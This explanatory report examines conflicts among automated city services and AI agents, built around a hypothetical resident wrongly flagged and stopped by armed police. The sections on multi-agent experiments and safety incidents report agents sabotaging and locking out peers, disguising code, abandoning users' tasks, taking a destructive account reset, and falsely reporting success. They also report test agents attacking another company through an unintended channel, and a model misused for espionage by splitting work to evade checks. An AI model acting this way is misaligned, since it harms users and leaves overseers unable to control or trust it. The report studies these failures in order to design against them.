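A group based at the University of Virginia began by asking how often the automated services of a future city would conflict. Ma, Preum and colleagues (2016), in *Detection of Runtime Conflicts among Services in Smart Cities*, listed 41 such services, including gunshot detection, a terrorism monitor and a dispatcher that sends ambulances to patients it monitors. Two services can conflict over a device, as when one tries to turn a traffic light red and the other tries to turn it green. They can conflict over the environment, as when one keeps cars away because the air is bad and another sends extra buses. They can also conflict over people, as when the city lets pollution rise for a while to clear a traffic jam and residents with asthma suffer.

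For two services picked at random, the chance of a conflict was 31% over devices, 51% over the environment and 78% over people. With five services, some conflict was close to certain. Nobody was operating these services together, so the figures depend on the group's own descriptions of what each would do.

The group also used 61 days of traffic, parking, weather and pollution data from Aarhus, Denmark, to work out when eight of the services would have acted. A service that directs drivers to car parks would have clashed 2,503 times with one that limits traffic in polluted streets, or 98% of the times the pollution service acted. Some other pairs would have clashed only six times. Many of these conflicts are trade-offs that cities already make, such as sending taxis to a concert on an evening with bad air, so the number of conflicts does not measure the danger. Still, rules agreed in advance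 would have settled only a minority of the conflicts.

The 2016 design included a module to protect individuals by checking all the messages services sent to one person for contradictions. It would have done little for Lena, because the systems in her city sent messages about her rather than to her.

### CityGuard's check before an action

*CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) turned part of the idea into a working program that sits between a city's services and its equipment. In one example, a traffic service diverts cars past a residential area where a factory already emits carbon monoxide. The service and the factory each stay within the limit, but together they exceed it. The program checks for seven types of conflict but leaves out the 2016 category of conflicts over people.

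| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Device, opposite | Two services give a device opposite commands | One turns a signal green, the other red |
| Device, numeric | They request different values | A speed of 70 mph or 60 mph |
| Device, duration | They request different lengths of time | Ten minutes of green for ambulances, or red every two minutes |
| Environment, single | One action breaks a limit by itself | Diverting traffic to clean the air jams another road |
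| Environment, additive | Actions that are safe alone break a limit together | A public event and an emergency are too loud in combination |
| Environment, opposite | Actions have contrary effects | One service evacuates an area while another sends cars there |
| Environment, dependent | An action goes ahead without its prerequisite | Cars enter a street before a crew has fixed a leak |

CityGuard intercepts each command before it reaches the equipment. It first runs the command alone in a traffic simulator, starting from the current state of the streets, and rejects it if the result breaks a city rule, such as the rule that no emergency vehicle may wait more than 10 seconds at a junction. CityGuard then compares commands to the same device, and simulates the remaining commands together to find their combined effects. If two commands clash, the one from the more important field takes priority.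 The suggested order is safety, emergency, environment, traffic, though each city can set its own. Within a field, CityGuard chooses the command that did better in the simulation.

Ma and colleagues tested CityGuard on a simulation of lower Manhattan with 102 streets, 454 traffic lights and traffic based on real counts. Ten services ran at 20 locations. The congestion service took 42,048 actions in one hour, and about 74% of them conflicted with the air-pollution service. With all ten services running, CityGuard cut waiting times in traffic by 35%.

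The results for emergency vehicles are more mixed. With no automated services, these vehicles waited 9.5 seconds. The service that closes streets around accidents raised this to 19.3 seconds, and CityGuard brought it back to 9.6, so it only removed the delay the service had added. The gain was clearer for the service that turns lights green for emergency vehicles. Alone, it cut their wait to 3.2 seconds but nearly tripled the number of traffic jams. With CityGuard, the wait was 3.4 seconds and most of the extra jams disappeared.

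These results probably overstate how well CityGuard works. It predicts the effects of a command with the same simulator that stands in for the city, so its forecasts are more accurate than they would be on real streets. The definition of "collision" also covers any case in which a vehicle came too close to the one in front, so the 20 collisions it prevented were not necessarily crashes.

CityGuard's order of priority would not have helped Lena, because sending armed police is a safety action and would outrank a request from a home assistant. The dependent type of conflict fits her case better. If the city made a current flag a prerequisite for dispatch, CityGuard could block the dispatch once somebody had cancelled the flag, much like the rule for dispatchers in the STPA of her morning. But this works only if every service submits its commands to one program, in one format, with the prerequisites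 stated. Such an arrangement is close to the singular governance Reid and colleagues describe, and a retailer or a maker of home assistants has little reason to accept it.

### CityResolver's choice among compromises

A fixed order of priority can throw away harmless actions just because they come from a less important service. Ma, Stankovic and Feng, in *CityResolver*, replaced it with a choice among several compromises. The program gives each requested action a weight *w* for its importance and a variable *μ*, which is 1 if the city accepts the action and 0 if it refuses. It then looks for the combination with the highest total:

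w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

No combination may include two contradictory actions, or an action without another that it depends on, or more than one of several alternatives.

In their example, a traffic service requests seven green lights along First Avenue, and an emergency service requests three along East 4th Street to take a patient to hospital. The streets cross, and the light at the crossing cannot be green for both. Each green light has a weight of 1 for the traffic service and 2 for the emergency service. The best combination gives the ambulance all three of its lights and First Avenue the other six, for a total of 12. If First Avenue gets the light at the crossing instead, the ambulance loses that light and a second one that depends on it, and the total falls to 9. A rule that accepted only the highest-priority service would have refused all seven lights on First Avenue, although six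 of them did not conflict with the emergency request.

CityResolver simulates the best few combinations of actions and shows how badly each would break the city's rules. An official picks one, or sets a rule in advance for the program to apply. In tests, the program generated its options within a second for conflicts of up to 100 actions, although an official might need longer to choose.

| Services in conflict | Violated requirements, no control | With CityGuard | With CityResolver |
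|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Traffic, parking, events | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two air-pollution services, noise, events | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency, accident, repairs, pedestrians, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 |

In the first conflict, the improvement meant a longer wait for emergency vehicles, 9.8 seconds with CityResolver compared with 6.7 with CityGuard, though this was still just inside the 10-second limit. Carbon monoxide fell from 68 milligrams to just under its limit of 40. Whether that reduction justifies the longer wait depends on how sick the patients are, which the count of violated requirements does not include.

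Ma and colleagues offer three measures of how badly a limit is breached: the worst breach, the share of time in breach, and the total breach added up over time. They point out that these can rank the same breaches differently. A very loud noise for two minutes is worse than a moderate one for twelve on the first measure but better on the second. The share of time would be a poor measure for an armed stop, because a minute at gunpoint would look almost harmless. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give the stop, which raises the same dispute over how to weigh harms as the mall's threshold for passing on a flag.

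### Smart-home apps that set each other off

Conflicts of this kind already occur among simple household rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, a rule might open the window when the television comes on if the room is above 30°C. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) identified seven patterns in which one rule's action interferes with another rule when a home runs apps from different developers.

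In a test of one of the patterns, two apps both responded to the television, one by opening the window in hot weather and the other by closing it in rain. On a hot, rainy day, both conditions held, and the window's switch unpredictably ended up sometimes on and sometimes off.

In another pattern, one rule triggers a second without the owner intending it. An owner on the way home turns on the television remotely to catch a live show, which also opens the window and gives a burglar a way in. An action can also disable a later check. A rule that turns off a floor lamp at bedtime to save energy can stop a detector that relies on the lamp from raising the alarm during a real break-in.

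One system set off another in this way twice during Lena's morning, through the discount and the welfare concern. Chi and colleagues built a program, HomeGuard, that extracts the rules from each app's code, searches for harmful combinations and warns the owner before a new app is installed. They found many such combinations among apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. However, HomeGuard needs to read every app's code, and the companies in Lena's city would be unlikely to share theirs with one another. A check at installation would also miss a rule that a supplier changed later, or software that learns its behaviour from data.

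Newer projects use language models for part of this work. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system that stores a home's devices, rules and physical effects in a graph, which a language model uses to trace and explain conflicts. According to the paper, language models are unreliable at this when the prompt leaves out how the devices are arranged and affect one another. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) compares direct negotiation, mediation and fixed procedures for language-model agents that compete over a power grid. It lists partial information, fragmented authority and bad timing among the common causes of conflict, and all three were present in Lena's city at 11:07. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey of language-model agents for city services, describes the field as "still in its early stages".

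### Three agents with incompatible instructions

AI agents can retaliate, unlike the rules in a smart home. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages. The copies did not know about one another at the start. Each had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

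With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and started to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised code as another agent's work.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. In many of the successful runs, agents left notes explaining the conflict, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

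Some Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict themselves with a contest over which programming language ran fastest. The losing agents then abandoned the task their users had given them. None of those users had agreed to the contest, so even a peaceful settlement between agents can leave users worse off.

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the design made conflict very likely because only one language could win and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to shut one another out. In Lena's city, by contrast, the home AI cannot disable the mall's cameras, and the mall does not want to stop the home AI. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when two companies' agents have administrator rights over the same system than about flags passed from one system to the next.

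### Facts that only one agent knows

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to the lost cancellation. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Over 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

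In Lena's city, only the home AI has heard her say that she is fine. If the other systems behaved like most of these groups, delivering the message would not be enough, because it would be a single piece of evidence against a purchase, a camera and an address that all seem consistent with one another. That is a reason to require reassessment after a cancellation, as in the STPA, rather than let the recipient decide how much weight to give the message.

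Giving more weight to lone messages is also risky. Anthropic also tested an agent that had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still decided correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. No single level of trust solves both problems, because an agent that trusted every message more would do better in the group discussions but worse here. The false "I'm fine" from an abusive partner is an example of the problem in this second test.

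Copies of a model also tend to do the same thing at the same moment. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their work an identical name. In another, agents sharing a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Each agent was only trying to get its own job through, much as each Waymo taxi asked for help during the San Francisco power cut. Agents competing on price matched each other to the penny even without a private channel, a result similar to the higher margins at German petrol stations.

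Working together can also help. In a search for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient.

### Agents among strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents placed among people, whereas Anthropic's agents mostly dealt with one another. Each of the six had an email account, a long-term memory and access to a chat server, and could run commands on its own machine. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices and libellous claims to other agents.

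In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved twice. The agent then reported that the reset was complete, but it had lost access to its own mail and had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

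In several other cases, agents also reported success when they had not completed the task. Under the rule in Lena's case, whoever cancels a flag must receive confirmation, but an agent like these could reply "flag withdrawn" while the flag was still active. A safer design would let the home AI and the dispatcher check the flag's status in the system that holds it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible, and did not estimate how often they happen. They also gave strangers direct access to the agents, which the makers of the agent software warn against. The agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act independently.

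### Groups that no one can correct

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent is "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction from people. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites this result as one of several signs that safe parts do not guarantee a safe group. Leveson makes the same point about reliable components.

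Suppose the mall's system and the screening system each delete a flag when their own operator requests it, but once an hour each also copies any flag it lacks from the other. If the mall's operator deletes Lena's flag, the mall's system restores it within an hour from the screening agency's copy. If the agency then deletes its copy, the screening system restores it from the mall's. Both systems carry out every deletion, but the flag remains unless both operators delete it between one round of copying and the next. Rahinah Ibrahim's name likewise returned to the central terrorist database twice after its removal, though at least once on separate grounds.

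Monitoring has a similar gap. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless, so checks on individual tasks didn't stop it. Anderson also cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. By contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce, though Anderson suspects that realistic spread is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

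In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked another company, Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to communicate that OpenAI did not intend, and at least one cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Unlike the earlier choices in an informational cascade, the peers' actions were no evidence of whether the attack was allowed. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the channel were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have reinforced the behaviour more than caused it.

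### From copies of one model to a mixed city

The agents in each of Anthropic's groups were copies of one model. Shapira and colleagues used two models from different developers, but all four agents on one chat server used one model, and both agents on the other server used the other. Lena's systems come from different suppliers, and some may not use a language model at all.

Different systems should share fewer mistakes than identical ones. If the mall's software mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, a different program looking at the same footage has a fair chance of getting it right. Anderson therefore recommends using a model from another family to monitor agents. The advantage disappears if the second program only copies the first one's output.

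Conflicts may also be harder to end in a mixed city. The Claude agents ended their conflict by leaving plain-English notes for copies of themselves. A discount engine can't read such a note, and another company's agent might treat it as attempted manipulation, as its developer may well have trained it to do.

Training against manipulation can have side effects. In a simulated business competition, some Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help them resist hostile agents, according to Anderson, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model. A single developer could make that change for all its own agents, but nobody could retrain all four of Lena's systems.

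The services in the simulated cities do differ in purpose, as Lena's systems do, but one central program controls them all, and none keeps a file on a resident. The results apply best to a city that has already given somebody the authority to block an action.

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". The failures may be rare, but few people are looking for them. Anderson notes that developers' published reports on testing new models include very few tests of several agents together.

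A more useful experiment would connect products from several suppliers and feed them the records of thousands of simulated residents, a few of them dangerous. The experimenters could attach cancellations to flags in half the runs, and count how many harmless residents faced armed police and how many attackers nobody stopped.

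## Who is responsible when several systems contribute to one harm

Suppose the armed police reach the mall and hold Lena at gunpoint before they learn she is harmless. The retailer's discount helped cause this, because without it she would not have had the knives. The retailer is probably not to blame, since it had no reason to expect that an offer on kitchenware would end in an armed stop. It could still owe Lena an account of who received her purchase record and why.

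A party causes a harm if the harm depended on what the party did. It is to blame if it also knew, or should have known, what might follow, and could have acted differently. It is accountable if others can require it to explain its conduct, whether or not it was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability, which mainly concerns who has to pay.

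### Many hands and ready excuses

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contributed to a harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in governments, where many officials shape each decision. He preferred to judge each official by whether their conduct was a cause of the harm and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole.

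Each operator in Lena's city can offer an excuse. The mall can say that another system would have passed on the flag if it had not. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse clears one party, it clears them all, leaving nobody responsible for something that several of them did. The home AI's maker can say that it did not know how the mall would interpret a welfare concern. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable.

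Thompson concedes that blaming individuals has a limit, because everyone's errors added together can still fall short of the harm. Somebody at the feed's operator left cancellations out of the terms of use, a small oversight compared with pointing a gun at an innocent woman.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for what computers do, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) have revisited for machine learning. The four are many hands, treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as though it were a moral actor, and letting companies own software without answering for what it does. Lena might meet all four when she phones each company. The mall tells her that "the system" flagged her, the feed's operator calls the lost cancellation a known limitation, and the home AI's terms of service disclaim all liability.

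### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that with some machines there is nobody to blame. A person is responsible only for what she can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user by providing instructions. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

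A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this arrangement, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. The maker cannot remove such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. Society must then either stop using these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

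In Lena's case the responsibility gap is narrow, because people decided that the feed would carry concerns but not cancellations and that the mall would treat a welfare concern as a warning. People also set the threshold at which the mall would forward a flag. None of this required a machine that learns. A gap in Matthias's sense could have opened if the mall's software had learned on its own to flag sleepless people with new knives.

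Even then, Thompson's standard would conflict with Matthias's. Matthias says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not rule out a particular error, and so does not help settle who is responsible. Thompson thinks it is enough to foresee the kind of error. Thompson's view is more convincing here. On the invented figures used earlier, an operator that scans the whole city can expect about 30,000 false flags. It cannot know which residents will be wrongly flagged, but it can decide what happens to them next.

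### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand what was happening. French investigators listed the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

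Elish adds that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The mall could achieve the same effect by stating in its contract that "a police dispatcher reviews every flag". Any false alarm that ends in an armed stop would then be, by definition, the dispatcher's mistake.

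No crumple zone formed around the technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and the press learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects the operator to take the blame when an accident gets heavy publicity at once, and when the operator had some information or authority but not enough. The officer and the dispatcher in Lena's case fit that description, as does the principal at Kenwood, who reported a cancelled alert through a system that others had designed.

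An operator can still be at fault under this concept. The driver in Tempe was watching a video, and Elish accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The test is whether a person's share of the blame matches their share of the control, and people can disagree about both shares.

### Duties assigned in advance

Thompson proposes addressing the problem of many hands by appointing people to prevent the next disaster, as well as looking for whoever caused the last one. These named overseers would monitor how the parts of an organisation fit together and fix any defects or recommend changes. If they neglect this and a disaster follows, we know whom to blame, even if dozens of people were involved. Thompson acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

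In Lena's city, most of the duties would follow from the constraints in the STPA of her morning, with a named party for each.

| Party | Duty assigned in advance | Did it fail in this duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Home AI's maker | Get confirmation that a cancellation has arrived | Yes |
| Feed operator | Send each cancellation wherever the flag went | Yes |
| Mall | Record what each flag rests on, and reassess it if part is withdrawn | Only if it kept no record, since no cancellation reached it |
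| Screening agency | Check that the flags still stand before sending police | Yes |
| Retailer | Mark purchases that a discount prompted | Yes, if anyone had thought to impose the duty |

Three parties would now be clearly at fault for the lost cancellation, which was previously nobody's fault. Because responsibility would still be divided, Thompson wants an overseer for the whole arrangement. He requires the overseer to be independent and knowledgeable, and recognises that these requirements conflict, because people usually learn how an organisation works by being close to it. The feed's operator knows which systems subscribe but depends on them for income. A city regulator would be independent but would know little beyond what the companies reported. Neither has authority over a national-security agency.

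Thompson also wants inquiries to name individual mistakes, so that they can separate them from structural defects. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to blame anyone. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". The Überlingen inquiry is a good counterexample to Thompson's view, since it produced specific recommendations without assigning blame. Witnesses may also talk more freely to an inquiry that cannot punish them.

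Duties would not cover every case. Even if everyone does what the table requires and the mall reassesses Lena on the footage and the knives alone, its system could still request the police. She would then be held at gunpoint although nobody had broken a rule. Matthias describes a similar case that involves no learning machine, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss, as it often does through taxes and insurance. Society could also bear the losses of people like Lena. But whoever chose the threshold at which such stops would happen can still owe her an explanation.

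### Degrees of responsibility

Saying that several parties each caused a harm does not say how much each contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure. Take one contribution to an outcome, and let k be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contribution became decisive, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The contribution's degree of responsibility is then:

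1/(k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

Now suppose the home AI, the mall's cameras and the screening software can each flag a shopper, and police go to the mall whenever at least two of them have flagged the same person.

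| What happened | Home AI | Mall | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home AI and mall flag independently; screening does not flag | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three flag independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Home AI flags; mall and screening both copy it | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Home AI flags; mall copies it; screening copies the mall | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

With exactly two flags, the police don't go out if either one is removed. With three independent flags, removing one leaves two, which is still enough, so no flag is decisive unless one of the others is removed first. If the mall and the screening software both copy the home AI, the home AI's flag is decisive because neither copy would exist without it. Removing only one copy leaves the original and the other copy. In the last row, the mall's flag is also decisive because the screening software's flag depends on it. An investigator therefore needs to know which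 system copied which, not just that copying took place.

These figures describe what would have happened if a flag had never existed. Withdrawing it later is different, because copies already made can remain.

Under this measure, an independent flag from a third system oddly lowers the first two systems' degrees of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, although neither has behaved differently. With ten independent flags, each system's degree would be 1/9. A company could therefore reduce its degree by encouraging others to watch the same people.

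A low degree of responsibility is partly reasonable if ten systems independently flagged a shopper, because no single company could have kept the police away and the dispatcher would have had far better grounds for sending them. But giving everyone a low degree comes close to accepting the excuse that somebody else would have done it. Chockler and Halpern partly anticipate this problem by suggesting that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. The degrees also add up to 2 in the table's top row and 1½ in the next, so they are not shares of a whole and can't be used directly to divide damages.

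Chockler and Halpern suggest refinements, such as giving contributions different weights. If the mall's flag weighs three times as much as each of the others, its degree of responsibility with three independent flags rises to 3/4, while theirs stay at 1/2. Somebody would have to justify the weights, and they make no difference when there are only two flags. Another candidate is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It would give each of two flags 1/2 and each of three flags 1/3, so the shares add up to 1 but still fall as more systems join.

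The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the model. If the mall would not have flagged Lena without the knives, and only the home AI and the mall flagged her, the marketing system's discount has degree of responsibility 1, the same as either flag. An analyst who leaves out the discount would miss this. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a version that considers what is normal, because people judge causes partly by what is unusual. Under that version, a routine flag might count for less than an officer drawing a gun, which could push blame back towards the nearest human.

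People's judgements of responsibility follow Chockler and Halpern's measure fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility to members of groups playing a triangle-counting game. A version of the measure predicted their answers better than either whether each player was decisive or how far off each player's count was. This is evidence of how people assign responsibility, and their judgements could be wrong.

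### Blame and who should have known about the copying

A party's action can be decisive even if the party had no way of knowing it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a party's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

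Suppose the home AI's maker believes that the other two systems check people independently and that each wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. When the home AI flags a harmless person, the chance that another system will also flag her and bring the police is about 2%, so the maker's degree of blame for an armed stop is about 0.02. If the maker knows that both systems copy whatever the home AI posts, the home AI's flag always brings the police and is always decisive, so the maker's degree of blame is 1.

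Knowing more can instead lower the mall's degree of blame. Suppose the home AI has already flagged Lena, and the mall copies the flag, believing that the screening software will check her independently. The mall expects its copy to be decisive in 99% of cases, so its degree of blame is almost 1. If the mall knows that the screening software will also copy the home AI, its degree of blame falls to 1/2. Under the formula, the mall can therefore use the excuse that Thompson rejects, so the formula alone should not settle how much the mall is to blame.

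What a party believed may matter less than what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure, although the medical literature documents the danger. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if judged by what he knew, but high if judged by what he should have known.

Double counting has been in the engineering literature since the 1990s, so a company that combines flags from other systems has little excuse for not knowing about it. The mall knew its flag used the welfare concern, because its staff or supplier configured it that way, and it should have said so whenever it passed the flag on. The feed's operator knew which systems subscribed. The screening agency received flags from several sources and could have checked how often their false alarms coincided. Its failure to check is the hardest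 to excuse, because it also had the power to send armed police.

The home AI's maker bears an intermediate share of the responsibility. It could not inspect the mall's software, but it chose to post to a feed that strangers' systems could read, and it could have asked what those systems did with its posts. The dispatcher and the officers saw only flags that seemed to agree. Unless the flags showed where they came from, nobody could reasonably expect them to know otherwise.

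### Finding the faulty step with software

All of these judgements require someone to reconstruct what happened. Researchers have begun to automate part of that work for groups of agents built on language models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a dataset called Who&When. A program reads the record of a failed run and must name the agent most responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

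Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because an agent usually acts several times in a run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know the step.

Methods have improved since. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, attributes much of the difficulty to long, repetitive logs, and reports a small program that beats language models at finding the faulty step and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents a method that traces how errors spread from one agent to the next, and reports that it had the best step accuracy of the methods compared on both parts of Who&When. Every method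 compared was still much worse at finding the faulty step than at finding the responsible agent. The new method was also less accurate at identifying the agent on some of the longer runs.

Who&When is a small test of 184 failed runs, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) traces to two agent systems using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its answer key is more trustworthy because the developers inserted the cause of each failure themselves.

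The same procedure limits what the test can show about a case like Lena's, because it selects failures that one inserted error was enough to produce. These correspond to a k of 0 in Chockler and Halpern's measure. When three systems flag someone independently, no single flag is decisive, but a program that must name one culprit will still do so. Researchers have started to relax the assumption that each failure has a single culprit. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that approaches each failure from several perspectives and requires the program to explain each faulty step and say what the agent should have done. These answers come closer to an account of the failure than a name does, although another language model grades the explanations.

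Some benchmarks also give credit for near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a score that accepts any answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That is precise enough for an engineer debugging one company's agents. In Lena's case, the lost cancellation and the dispatch are consecutive steps that belong to different organisations, so being off by one step means blaming the wrong organisation.

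The programs also need a complete record of every agent's output at every step, in the right order. In Lena's case, the record would include the home AI's posts and its cancellation, the feed's delivery records, the inputs to the mall's flag, the screening agency's searches and the dispatcher's log. The systems' clocks would have to agree to within seconds, and each flag would have to keep the same identifier across systems.

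No single organisation holds all of this information, and each has reasons not to share its part. The home AI's log records Lena's sleep and conversations, the mall's supplier may treat its scoring rules as a trade secret, and the screening agency will probably say its searches are classified. Anything they share might also be used as evidence against them. Omnilert has withheld the picture of Taki Allen, and OpenAI has withheld most of the Tumbler Ridge conversations.

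The owners could instead share only each flag's identifier, time, source and current status. That record would show which systems copied a flag from which others and where its cancellation stopped spreading, without revealing Lena's sleep data. An investigator could use it to work out the degrees in the table, but someone at the mall or its supplier would have to explain the rule that made the mall's system treat a tired woman as a threat.

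## What the law lets an injured person claim, and from whom

Suppose that after the armed stop Lena develops post-traumatic stress, pays for therapy and misses a month of work. To get compensation, she has to choose a defendant and prove her claim from records that other people hold. American law gives her strong powers to get those records once a lawsuit is under way, but it protects the police and the security agency from many claims. European Union law entitles her to some of those records before she sues, and from December 2026 it makes more software companies liable without proof of fault.

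### Negligence claims in the United States

| American claim | What Lena must prove | Records she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against a company | It owed her a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The feed's delivery log, the mall's scoring rule, contracts, earlier complaints |
| Civil-rights claim, against local officers | They violated a constitutional right that earlier cases had clearly established | Body-camera footage, dispatch recordings, the flag as the officers saw it |
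| Civil-rights claim, against the city | A city policy or custom caused the violation | Dispatch rules, training records, outcomes of earlier flags |
| Federal Tort Claims Act, against the US government | A federal employee did something for which state law would make a private person liable, and no exception applies | The screening system's inputs and the staff's instructions |

A careless company can escape liability if a later event, which American courts call a superseding cause, broke the causal link between its carelessness and the injury. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a roadworks site in New York State, badly injuring a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but New York's highest court upheld the finding against the contractor because a proper barrier should have prevented a car from entering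 the site, and that was the danger that caused the injury.

The mall would struggle to argue that the police response was unforeseeable, since it sent the flag to prompt one. Its better defence is that American courts generally don't hold people liable for an arrest just because they gave the police honest information and left the decision to them. Lena would answer that the mall gave the police a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Her case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that staff knew most such flags were wrong.

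The feed's operator could foresee that subscribers would act on outdated concerns. The home AI's maker could foresee a knock on Lena's door, but whether it could foresee an armed stop depends on what it knew about the feed's subscribers. The retailer had no reason to expect an armed stop, so it has the strongest defence.

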